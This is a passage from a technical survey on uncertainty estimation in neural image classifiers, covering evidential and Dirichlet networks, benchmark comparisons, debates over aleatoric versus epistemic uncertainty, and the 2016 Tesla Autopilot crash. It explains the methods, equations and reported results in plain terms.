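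Shen and colleagues' result for the Prior Network differs from the 98.2 that Malinin and Gales reported against SVHN in 2019. They trace the difference largely to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal signals using the average and spread of the current batch. Removing these layers improved detection. Familiar and unfamiliar images also had opposing effects on training, and the loss fluctuated so much that Shen and colleagues had to select the final model by accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the Prior Network scored only 61.6 against TinyImageNet test images, even though TinyImageNet was also its unfamiliar training set. Belief matching scored 71.4 without training on unfamiliar images.

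For the density methods, they point to feature collapse. They trained a Posterior Network whose encoder reduces each image to two numbers, so that the feature space could be plotted. The density estimate worked as intended, giving high uncertainty away from the training data. But the encoder mapped unfamiliar images to the same region as familiar ones, so both received high density.

The methods differ less in selective classification. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions by maximum probability ranged from 86.4 to 90.4. On CIFAR-100, Fisher-EDL scored highest at 86.1, just ahead of the bootstrap student at 85.7, but it classified only 55.9% of the images correctly, compared with 65.4% for the student. AUROC measures how well the maximum probability separates a network's own correct and wrong predictions, so a network with many easily detected mistakes can score higher than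 a more accurate one.

The student's detection scores improved as the number of networks it learned from rose from 5 to 100, particularly on CIFAR-100, so achieving its advantage takes a lot of computation.

### α₀ as a learned familiarity score

If the extras and the particular evidential loss matter so little, something simpler may explain why these networks detect unfamiliar images at all. Shen and colleagues argue that they work as energy-based detectors, which Liu and colleagues had proposed for ordinary classifiers. The training loss of such a detector is

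$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\ln \pi_y\big]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \tau\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]\Big)$$

The developer chooses the weight τ and the margins m_in and m_out. Familiar inputs should have energy below m_in, and unfamiliar inputs should have energy above m_out.

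In a Dirichlet network, the energy E(x) is −ln α₀. Shen and colleagues set m_in to −ln ν and m_out to −ln K, which turns the two penalties into

$$\max\Big(0,\,\ln\frac{\nu}{\alpha_0}\Big)^2 \quad\text{(familiar)}, \qquad \max\Big(0,\,\ln\frac{\alpha_0}{K}\Big)^2 \quad\text{(unfamiliar)}$$

With three classes and ν = 99, suppose the network gives both a cat and a tractor a precision of 20. The cat's penalty is 2.56, which pushes its precision up towards 99. The tractor's penalty is 3.60, which pushes its precision down towards 3. The reverse KL loss of a Prior Network pushes in the same directions, and is lowest at a precision of 102 for the cat and 3 for the tractor. With either method, cross-entropy or its equivalent trains the class probabilities, and the precision α₀ serves as a familiarity score.

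The energy loss penalizes precision on one side only, so a cat with a precision of 5,000 incurs no penalty, whereas reverse KL would pull the precision back to 102. The energy loss also does not constrain the class probabilities of unfamiliar inputs. An output of (2.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the tractor has a precision of 3 and incurs no penalty, even though it gives "cat" a probability of 0.93. The flat target of a Prior Network rules out this output.

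Most evidential methods train without unfamiliar examples, so their training raises the Dirichlet's total concentration on familiar inputs but doesn't directly lower it on unfamiliar ones. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that a smaller penalty weight λ improved detection on CIFAR-10, since a smaller λ sets a higher target for familiar inputs and leaves more room below it for unfamiliar ones. Their paper calls the improvement universal in the text but only general in the graph's caption.

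### Benchmarks from 2026

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods, with three runs each, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and much larger images. They split the unfamiliar images into "near" sets, which resemble the known classes, and "far" sets, which don't. The table shows the area under the accuracy-rejection curve for selective classification and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images, both out of 100.

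| Method | ImageNet, selective | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, selective | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax network | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 99.3 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Ensemble of ten | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 99.7 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Same ensemble, credal score | 93.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 95.2 |
| Feature density | 92.8 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 99.5 | 89.9 | 93.5 |
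| Evidential network | 90.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 98.7 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| Posterior Network | 87.9 | 54.7 | 56.4 | 98.9 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The evidential network and the Posterior Network did worse than a plain softmax network in every column. On ImageNet, the Posterior Network was only slightly better than guessing. The Natural Posterior Network appears only in the CIFAR-10 results. It scored 25.6 on near images and 22.0 on far ones, the same reversal that Shen and colleagues found with their own implementation.

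The feature-density method from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* fits a Gaussian to each class in the feature space of a trained classifier and scores an input by how low its density is. It uses one network and no Dirichlet, and it beat the plain network on far images from both datasets.

The credal score uses the same ten trained networks as the ensemble row. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. These bounds define a set of categorical distributions, and the score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in that set. Changing only the score raised the AUROC by up to 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, a larger gain than many papers report for a new method.

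Hofman and colleagues took their settings from the original papers, which may put the evidential network at a disadvantage. They raised its penalty weight to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, while Shen and colleagues used 0.0001 and found small weights best. On ImageNet, they also started every method from a network already trained with softmax and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs. Neither results table includes a distilled ensemble or a Prior Network, so the study gives no ImageNet score for the Dirichlet method that did best in 2024. An ensemble took roughly 25 hours of computing to train on ImageNet, and a single network took 3 hours.

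A smaller comparison in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) produced a similar ranking. Ray trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, on 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, and on pure random noise.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100, 50 classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax network | 85.9 | 82.7 | 91.4 | 86.7 |
| Same network, energy score | 83.8 | 85.5 | 94.8 | 88.0 |
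| Same network, distance to nearest neighbours | 85.0 | 84.9 | 99.1 | 89.7 |
| Same network, Mahalanobis distance | 60.7 | 57.5 | 85.6 | 67.9 |
| Ensemble of five | 87.7 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| Evidential network | 84.3 | 79.5 | 93.7 | 85.8 |

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an image's features to those of the closest training images. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the closest class average, adjusted for how much the features vary in each direction. The energy score needed no special training and had a higher average than the evidential network, even though plain cross-entropy does not determine the overall level of the logits.

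Small gaps in this table deserve little weight because Ray trained each single network only once. The plain network also probably stopped training too early, since it classified only 87.1% of the test images correctly, while an ensemble of five such networks reached 95.3%. The evidential network reached 82.0%. Ray's own detector, which combines Mahalanobis distance on features from two layers with a small trained scoring network, averaged 94.8, but it used a better-trained base network with 93.1% accuracy, and its scoring network had trained on other SVHN images.

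### Easy and hard unfamiliar images

The detection score depends on which unfamiliar images are used, and averaging over several collections hides how much. For a classifier of cats, dogs and foxes, a scanned digit is easy to detect as unfamiliar, but a wolf is hard because it has many of the features that count as evidence for "dog" or "fox".

Belief matching on CIFAR-10 scored 97.5 against house numbers but 87.4 against TinyImageNet, whose photographs show everyday objects and animals. Ray's evidential network beat both the plain network and the ensemble on random noise. On the 50 new classes from CIFAR-100, it scored 3 points less than the plain network and 8 less than the ensemble, so it ranked first of the three on noise but last on the new classes. The 2019 Prior Network for CIFAR-100 was also worse at detecting photographs similar to its training images.

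The near collections for ImageNet are harder still. One of them, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images from classes that people and networks easily confuse with the known ones. The feature-density method scored 12 points lower on near images than on far ones, and did worse than the plain network on the near ones. The ensemble's score fell by 4 points from far to near images, while the plain network scored about 78 on both.

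Mistakes in the test sets make the results harder to interpret. Some older collections of "unfamiliar" images for ImageNet contain objects from its 1,000 classes, so a detector is marked wrong for correctly treating them as familiar. NINCO, the other near collection, addresses this with 5,879 images that its creators checked one by one.

It is unclear whether the corrupted images in the tests of Shen and colleagues should count as unfamiliar or ambiguous. A blurred photograph of a cat is both to a network trained on sharp photographs, and the test counts a high epistemic score as correct whatever the reason. Results on these images varied widely. Models trained with the original evidential loss detected them with an AUROC of 98.7 on CIFAR-10 but 50.5, no better than guessing, on CIFAR-100.

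### Small deliberate changes

None of these tests use images chosen to fool the network. An adversarial attack changes an image so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough to change the predicted class. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the network to label the attacked copies correctly.

Malinin and Gales (2019) extended this defence to Prior Networks. The network learns to predict the correct class for an attacked image, but with more uncertainty than for the original. For example, a clean image of a cat could have the target (100, 1, 1), and its attacked copy a much flatter Dirichlet that still peaks towards "cat". If an attack still changes the predicted class, the higher uncertainty may reveal it.

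An attacker who knows the network and its detector must alter an image so that the network misclassifies it and also outputs a Dirichlet that looks like one for a natural image. This makes the attack harder because it constrains the precision as well as the class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, such attacks took more computation against these Prior Networks than against undefended networks, networks with standard adversarial training or networks that use Monte Carlo dropout. The extra computation is a useful defence, but it doesn't make the attacks impossible.

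*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) tested several kinds of Dirichlet model under adversarial attack. Small changes to the inputs made the uncertainty estimates unreliable for separating right predictions from wrong ones, detecting the attacks themselves and telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Adversarial training helped only slightly. Median smoothing, which takes the median uncertainty over many randomly perturbed copies of the input, helped considerably more, but it needs many passes through the network, and Dirichlet models were attractive because they need only one.

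## Can data uncertainty and model uncertainty be cleanly separated?

Benchmarks mostly evaluate one uncertainty measure at a time, so they don't show whether expected data uncertainty and mutual information measure different things. This question matters for ensembles and Bayesian networks as much as for Dirichlet models. Most research on it splits uncertainty into only two parts, data and epistemic.

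### The case for the distinction

The two kinds of uncertainty need different remedies because more labels help with rare foxes but not with smudged photographs. A developer who labels the photographs with the highest total uncertainty could end up labelling mostly smudged ones without improving the network.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument precise for a system that may decline to predict. The risk of a prediction is its expected loss under the true label probabilities, and the regret is the part of the risk that an ideal predictor would avoid. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1. With logarithmic loss, the risk is 1.204. The ideal predictor would incur 0.693, so the regret is 0.511.

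Now suppose the system must keep both its average risk and its average regret below set limits while answering as many inputs as possible. Paplhám and colleagues prove that it should reject the inputs with the highest values of

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \lambda \le 1$$

where A is the ideal predictor's loss, E is the regret, and the limits determine λ. At λ = ½ the score ranks inputs by total uncertainty, and at λ = 1 it ignores data uncertainty. Everywhere in between, the system needs both numbers.

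Data uncertainty and model uncertainty both have definite values when the true label probabilities are known, and a network can sometimes separate them, as the reverse KL Prior Network did on overlapping clouds of points. For photographs, researchers approximate the true probabilities by asking several people to label each image.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, used such labels for ImageNet and also found two scores that rank images differently. The Mahalanobis distance detected corrupted images better than any other method they tested, but was unrelated to how much people disagreed about an image. Its rank correlation with the uncertainty of a plain softmax network was 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The Mahalanobis detector had an advantage, because its developers' procedure fits it on corrupted images of the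 same severity as the test images. Its lead disappeared at the next level of severity.

### Definitions that disagree

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought about what aleatoric (data) and epistemic (model) uncertainty mean, and several of them contradict each other. For example, some researchers say epistemic uncertainty is greatest for a uniform distribution, and others say for one split between two extremes. A third group defines it by the density of training data near the input.

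The definition of data uncertainty is also disputed. Suppose the true probability of "cat" rises and then falls as some feature of the photograph increases, and the developer fits a model whose predicted probability can only rise or only fall. No amount of data will remove the resulting errors. One definition of data uncertainty is the loss that the best model of the chosen type would still have with unlimited data, which includes these errors. Another definition counts only the randomness of the label given the input, so the errors are epistemic because a more flexible model would remove them. The choice matters in practice because a developer who counts the errors as data uncertainty has no reason to try a better model.

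*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an earlier ICLR Blogposts essay by the same three researchers, recommends keeping the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but defining them each time and saying which task the estimate should serve. This modest recommendation doesn't settle which definition to use.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes replacing the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It notes that researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness of the training labels, the randomness of the test labels, the average entropy across a model's plausible parameter settings, and the entropy that would remain after training on infinite data. These four quantities are equal only in special cases.

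The replacement defines uncertainty, for a given decision and loss function, as the lowest expected loss that the decision-maker can achieve with their current beliefs. This is the variance for a single-number prediction with squared error, and the entropy for a probabilistic prediction with logarithmic loss. The reducible part is how much this expected loss would fall, on average, after collecting more data according to a stated plan. The split therefore depends on the loss, the learning method and the plan for collecting data. The definition works for any learning method, including a single network with no distribution over its parameters.

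The full split requires infinite future data, which nobody has. Practical estimates therefore use future labels simulated from the current model, which may be wrong. Mutual information is one such estimate. In simple problems with exact Bayesian updating, it was often far from the long-run reduction in uncertainty that followed, and closer to the information that the next single label would give about the parameters. This may explain why mutual information does well at choosing which inputs to label, where only the next few labels matter.

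### Two scores that rise and fall together

Even with agreed definitions, estimates of data and model uncertainty may be strongly correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues used ImageNet to train twelve methods that produce a second-order distribution, including ensembles, dropout, Sensoy and colleagues' evidential network and Posterior Network. They then computed expected data uncertainty and mutual information for every test image. The rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, so images that scored high on one tended to score high on the other. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the methods.

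Some correlation between data and model uncertainty is expected, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so a network learns less about the ambiguous ones. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this unavoidable part by correlating human disagreement with each model's epistemic score, and find a correlation of at most 0.45. Noise in both quantities lowers the measured correlation, so the unavoidable part could be larger.

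Paplhám and colleagues make a related objection. If a network errs mostly on ambiguous images, then the true regret and the true data uncertainty rise together, and accurate estimates of them should too. A high correlation between the estimates is therefore not a failure in itself. They prefer to test whether weighted sums of the two estimates rank inputs in the same order as weighted sums of the true values.

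For evidential networks, the loss function is enough to produce a high correlation. At the optimum, every familiar input has the same precision, so both scores depend only on the mean. With ν = 99 and three classes, they are:

| Photograph | α | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear cat | (100, 1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.0083 |
| Cat or dog, equally likely | (50.5, 50.5, 1) | 0.73 | 0.0090 |
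| The blurred animal | (34, 34, 34) | 1.09 | 0.0097 |

The scores rank the three photographs in the same order, although the mutual information hardly varies. A rank correlation treats these tiny differences the same as large ones.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem in medical images, where a network labels every pixel. It used lung scans, scans of throat tumours and photographs of the retina, which four or five specialists had outlined independently. It combined four ways of modelling data uncertainty with five ways of handling epistemic uncertainty, including leaving it out, which gave nineteen valid combinations.

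In theory, mutual information should be best at detecting unfamiliar images, and expected data uncertainty should be best at predicting where the specialists disagree. Christensen and colleagues compare the score U_c that theory recommends for a task with the score U_i that it doesn't recommend. For tasks where higher is better, their index is

$$\Delta = \frac{4}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{U_c}{U_i}\right) - 1$$

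If mutual information detects unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.90 and data uncertainty detects them with 0.80, Δ is 0.07. A value of 0 means the two scores do equally well. The index doesn't measure how strongly the scores depend on each other, so it is mainly useful for comparing models on the same data.

The recommended score performed best for most models and tasks, which supports the distinction more than the ImageNet correlations do. But with dropout and other methods that need only one training run, detection still depended on how the network modelled data uncertainty, although this should not have mattered. In every model that had an epistemic part, that part averaged less than a fifth of the data uncertainty, even on unfamiliar images, so total uncertainty was almost the same as data uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues call this epistemic collapse. Multiplying the epistemic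 part by a constant did not help.

Ensembles of five ordinary softmax networks did best overall, probably because separately trained networks differ more than variants of a single network. The study did not include evidential networks.

### A poor fit looks like noisy data

An ensemble detects model uncertainty only when its members disagree. Suppose every network in an ensemble is too small, or too strongly regularised, to tell dogs from foxes in side view. Given a clear side view of a fox, every member then assigns a probability of one half to "dog" and one half to "fox". Expected data uncertainty is 0.693 and mutual information is zero, even though the photograph is unambiguous.

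Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate the problem in regression, where the network predicts a number along with the variance of its noise. They generated data from

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = x^4$$

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve completes more than seven oscillations with almost no noise. For larger x it is smooth but noisy. An ideal estimate would show high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high data uncertainty on the right.

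An ensemble of small networks smoothed over the oscillations and reported the error as noise. This follows from the loss. If f is the true curve and f̂ is the network's prediction, the variance that fits the data best is

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2$$

At x = 0.1 the true noise variance is 0.0001. A network that predicted the wave's average there would estimate the variance at about 0.5, several thousand times too high. The ensemble's epistemic estimate stayed low in the same region because its members all made the same error.

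Jiménez and colleagues add that disagreement captures only part of the variation it should, because the members of an ordinary ensemble share one training set. As a reference, the researchers trained networks on 20 fresh datasets with 10 starting points each. The ensemble's estimate fell below this reference, and so did the estimates of the other methods they tried, including ensembles trained on resampled data. They advise users to check for bias separately and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. (They also use "data uncertainty" for the variation between training sets and "model uncertainty" for bias, so their terms don't match those of Malinin and Gales.)

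### Irreducible by which data?

Data uncertainty is irreducible only until someone finds something new to measure, which can turn it into epistemic uncertainty.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example of data uncertainty becoming epistemic. To adapt it to photographs, suppose a smudge is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and a new sensor shows a red or a blue light. One colour always means "cat" and the other always means "dog", but nobody knows which is which. Seeing a red light leaves the label at 50:50, so total uncertainty is still ln 2, or 0.693. All of it was data uncertainty before the sensor was added, but now all of it is epistemic, because anyone who knew the colour code would know the label. One labelled example with the sensor switched on is enough to reveal the code.

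Young's main construction challenges the definition with the opposite case, epistemic uncertainty that training data cannot reduce. Each input x is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit J, the same for every example, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When x is 0, the label is a fresh coin flip, independent of J. When x is 1, the label equals J. The model has to predict the label for x = 1, but all the training examples have x = 0, so they contain no information about J.

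The calculation goes as follows.

1. Before any data arrive, the label at x = 1 is 0 or 1 with probability one half, so total uncertainty is ln 2.
2. Someone who knew J would know the label. Expected data uncertainty is therefore zero, and mutual information is the whole ln 2.
3. Any particular sequence of n training labels has probability (½)ⁿ whether J is 0 or 1. By Bayes' rule, the sequence leaves J at 50:50, so mutual information is still ln 2 after ten examples or ten billion.
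4. A single example with x = 1 reveals J, and mutual information drops to zero.

This uncertainty is entirely epistemic under the usual measure, but not epistemic at all under the usual definition, which counts only the uncertainty that more training data removes. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

Young accepts that "reducible" can mean reducible by some data or other, but points out that one then has to say which data, so reducibility is no longer a property of the uncertainty alone. This agrees with *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, where the split depends on the plan for collecting data. Young also argues that people do use the literal definition in practice. For example, some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data, and researchers validate methods by showing that the estimate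 shrinks as the dataset grows.

The result also holds when the label isn't perfectly predictable. If the label at x = 1 matches J only 90% of the time, mutual information stays at 0.368 no matter how many examples with x = 0 are added. One example with x = 1 lowers it to 0.146, and further ones shrink it towards zero.

The exact contradiction holds only if the training inputs never include the query. If even a tiny share η of the training examples have x = 1, unlimited data will eventually reveal J and the contradiction disappears. The practical problem remains, however. With η at one in 10,000 and 5,000 training examples, Young's bound shows that mutual information in the noisy version is still at least 0.092, a quarter of its starting value.

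### Young's three kinds and the three kinds of 2018

Young replaces the two categories with three, which look much like the data, model and distributional uncertainty of Malinin and Gales:

| Photograph | Malinin and Gales | Young |
|---|---|---|
| The blurred animal | data | aleatoric |
| A clear fox, with five foxes in the training set | model | epistemic, reducible by more of the same data |
| An animal of a kind missing from the training set | distributional | epistemic, reducible only by data from elsewhere |

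Malinin and Gales classify uncertainty by its cause and Young by what would reduce it, so their categories don't always match. A query can be far from all the training data and still have no epistemic uncertainty, if every remaining hypothesis makes the same prediction there. Young gives an example with two candidate models that become indistinguishable far from the data, so the mutual information there is zero at every sample size. Malinin and Gales would still count such an input as coming from a different distribution.

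The kinds also differ mathematically. Young's hidden bit acts as a parameter, because anyone who knows it knows the true label probabilities for every input. It would therefore belong to the model uncertainty factor in the three-factor formula of 2018. This makes Young's third kind a subdivision of what Bayesians already called model uncertainty, and it needs no additional distribution over the simplex.

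A Prior Network would also describe the example poorly. Its target for an unfamiliar input is flat, which for two classes gives an expected data uncertainty of 0.5 and a mutual information of 0.193, while the correct values are 0 and 0.693. The correct distribution puts half its probability on the label being certainly 0 and half on it being certainly 1, so Nandy and colleagues' corner-heavy shape comes closer in this case.

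The tractor doesn't fit Young's scheme. One labelled example removes the uncertainty about J, but nobody can correctly label a tractor as a cat, a dog or a fox. The remedy is to reject it or add a class. Malinin and Gales included such inputs under distributional uncertainty, while Young's analysis assumes the query has a label from the known list.

Young's experiments are also relevant to the advice to treat ensemble disagreement as a lower bound. In the noisy version of the construction, the mutual information estimated from eight small networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, although the true value was 0.368 throughout. The networks had trained on many simulated tasks with different values of J, and their disagreement almost vanished because they all learned to predict one half, which is correct.

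Developers normally train a classifier on one fixed dataset. Young analyzes that case using linear models with more weights than examples. The data don't fully determine the weights of such models, so the trained models still differ, and they differ more when their random starting weights are more spread out. Doubling that spread quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions, whatever the true uncertainty is. An ensemble can therefore also overstate epistemic uncertainty, so users can't rely on its estimate as a lower bound.

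### Scoring the estimates against a known truth

Most of these disputes persist because nobody knows the true epistemic uncertainty for a real photograph. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which it is known. It keeps the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets but replaces the target values with synthetic ones, generated by drawing a function from a known distribution and adding known noise. This makes it possible to work out how plausible each function is given a training sample.

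They define epistemic uncertainty as the extra loss that a model's prediction should expect over all these plausible functions. With squared error it has two parts:

$$\text{epistemic} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\big]}_{\text{spread of plausible functions}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{error of the model's prediction}}$$

Here f̄ is the average of the plausible functions and f̂ is the model's prediction. Suppose the plausible values at some input have mean 3 and variance 1, the noise variance is 2, and the model predicts 5. Data uncertainty is 2 and epistemic uncertainty is 1 + (5 − 3)² = 5. The definition assigns a model's bias to the epistemic part, as Jiménez and colleagues want.

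Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods on 312 tasks that varied in their functions, noise and training data coverage. Across methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for data uncertainty. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, SNGP-Het and VLGP, did best on both, while an evidential regression network was one of the two worst. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of the plausible functions more closely than it followed the full epistemic uncertainty, which supports the complaint that these estimates miss bias.

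The framework also shows how strongly the two kinds of uncertainty are truly correlated. The true spread and the true data uncertainty had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The table compares the correlation between each method's two estimates with the true correlation, for both definitions of epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | Correlation between its estimates | Excess, if epistemic means spread | Excess, if epistemic means spread plus error |
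|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.36 | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.09 | +0.21 |
| Evidential regression network | 0.57 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| NGBoost-NIG, a tree-based method | 1.00 | +0.58 | +0.71 |

The ensemble's estimates were slightly less correlated than the true quantities under one definition and slightly more correlated under the other. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported, at least when epistemic uncertainty is defined as spread. Low entanglement didn't guarantee accuracy, and methods ranked differently on entanglement than on accuracy.

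These experiments cover only regression, so they don't directly test Dirichlet classifiers. The true values also depend on the families of functions the researchers chose. Methods did somewhat better when the data came from a family like their own, but the best and worst methods were the same for all three families.

Wizgall and colleagues also used the framework to check whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair test of epistemic uncertainty. They trained the methods on chemical measurements of white wine and tested how well each detected red wine. Red wine lies far from white wine in these measurements, and the methods that had done well against the known truth also detected it best. When the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, the ranking by detection no longer matched the ranking against the known truth. Ensembles now detected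 red wine best, and VLGP, which had detected it almost perfectly before, was barely better than guessing.

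## Why does the distinction matter for safe deployment?

Distinguishing ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones is useful only if people would respond to them differently. For example, Malinin and Gales suggested that a developer whose system receives inputs with high distributional uncertainty should collect training data like those inputs.

### An action for each shape

| Dirichlet | State of knowledge | Suitable action |
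|---|---|---|
| Sharp in a corner | The label is nearly certain | Act on the label |
| Sharp in the centre | The label probabilities are known, but they don't settle the label | Take a different measurement, ask a person or choose the least harmful option |
| Flat | The label probabilities are unknown | Withhold the prediction, fall back to a safe mode and collect data of that kind |

When the Dirichlet has a sharp central peak, an extra measurement has to be of a different type to help, such as radar when a camera sees only fog. A person helps if they know something the image doesn't show, such as a patient's history.

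If no further information is available, the system can still choose sensibly, because the class probabilities are reliable. Suppose that 10% of scans like this one show a cancer, that missing a cancer does 100 units of harm, and that an unnecessary biopsy does 5. Sending the patient home has an expected harm of 10, and a biopsy has an expected harm of 4.5, so the biopsy is better. In general, the expected harm of an action a is

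$$\sum_{c=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[\pi_c]\;\mathrm{harm}(a,c)$$

This formula uses only the mean of the Dirichlet. The parameters (10, 90) and (0.1, 0.9) both give cancer a probability of 10%, so they lead to the same choice. If the system must act now and the harms are known, the spread of the Dirichlet does not affect the choice.

The spread of the Dirichlet matters when a decision can wait. One more labelled scan of the same kind, if it showed cancer, would change the parameters from (10, 90) to (11, 90) and raise the probability of cancer from 10% to 11%. The same scan would change (0.1, 0.9) to (1.1, 0.9) and raise the probability from 10% to 55%. In the second case, a doctor should want that label before deciding.

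The spread of the Dirichlet also matters when the list of outcomes is incomplete. For a photograph of a tractor, the formula averages the harm over cats, dogs and foxes, although the object is none of these. A flat Dirichlet is then a reason to abandon the calculation and use a fallback that is safe whatever the object is.

### What an imperfect split costs

Suppose a system flags 1,000 inputs for high total uncertainty, of which 800 are ambiguous and 200 are unfamiliar. The developer has the budget to label 200 of them and wants to label the unfamiliar ones, adding new classes where necessary. A random selection of 200 would include about 40 unfamiliar inputs, because they make up a fifth of those flagged. A selection based on a score that separated the two groups perfectly would include all 200.

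Real scores fall in between. The next table assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, and that the developer labels the 200 inputs with the highest scores. The AUROC here compares unfamiliar inputs with ambiguous ones only.

| AUROC | Unfamiliar inputs labelled | Ambiguous inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 95 | 154 | 46 |
| 90 | 133 | 67 |
| 80 | 102 | 98 |
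| 70 | 78 | 122 |
| 50 | 40 | 160 |

Even a mediocre AUROC of 70 reaches nearly twice as many unfamiliar inputs as chance would. But published detection scores overstate what a developer can expect, because they usually compare unfamiliar images with all familiar ones, most of which are clear, whereas the flagged inputs are the hard cases. A score can also do worse than chance: the AUROC of 22.3 that Malinin and Gales got from mutual information on very noisy digits would reach only about 7 unfamiliar inputs.

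Treating an unfamiliar input as ambiguous is a worse mistake than wasting labels, because the system may then choose the "least harmful" option using meaningless probabilities. If the developer wants to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and the AUROC is 90, the required threshold catches 190 of the 200 but also withholds predictions for 347 of the 800 ambiguous inputs. A hospital could send all 537 to a radiologist, although that would remove much of the saving. A car that brakes hard for every doubtful object creates a new danger.

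### When total uncertainty is enough

Many systems can only answer or hand the input to a person. If all mistakes are equally bad, that choice depends only on the chance of a mistake, which is one minus the largest mean class probability. A prediction of 55% "cat" is wrong 45% of the time whether the cause is blur or a shortage of cats in the training set, provided that the 55% is accurate. The developer can therefore reject the least certain predictions without knowing why they are uncertain. This is the case λ = ½ in the rejection rule that Paplhám and colleagues derived.

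Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, who criticise the two-way split in general, recommend starting from the task. They point to methods that first check how far an input is from the training data and then check the uncertainty of the softmax output. Failing either check is enough to reject the prediction, and nobody has to decide which check measures aleatoric uncertainty. If the developer wants a different follow-up action for each kind of failure, the system can record which check failed.

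### The 2016 crash that Kendall and Gal cite

Driving is a standard example in this literature. Kendall and Gal open with the first death involving an assisted driving system, which they attribute to a perception system "confusing the white side of a trailer for bright sky". They argue that the system would likely have avoided disaster if it could have assigned high uncertainty to that prediction.

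The crash happened on May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned across the path of a Tesla Model S that was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph. Kendall and Gal cite a report by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2017), but the report does not mention the sky. It explains that the camera system classified objects using a large dataset of the rear ends of vehicles, in which the side of a trailer "would not be a 'true' target". The radar looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the automatic brakes worked only if the camera and the radar agreed.

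This was normal for the time. None of the dozen manufacturers NHTSA surveyed had designed its automatic braking to respond to crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing vehicle.

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, also investigated the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's data contain no sign that the system detected the truck, either as a moving vehicle or as a stationary object. Investigators recovered images from the car's camera, but none showed the crash. A witness said sun glare was not a problem.

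In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2016), Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. Later accounts made the claim more specific. In DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016), the camera "failed to distinguish" the trailer from the sky. In *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Tesla's explanation is that the vision system "incorrectly classified" the trailer as sky. Tesla's original sentence describes a failure to notice the trailer and doesn't mention classification.

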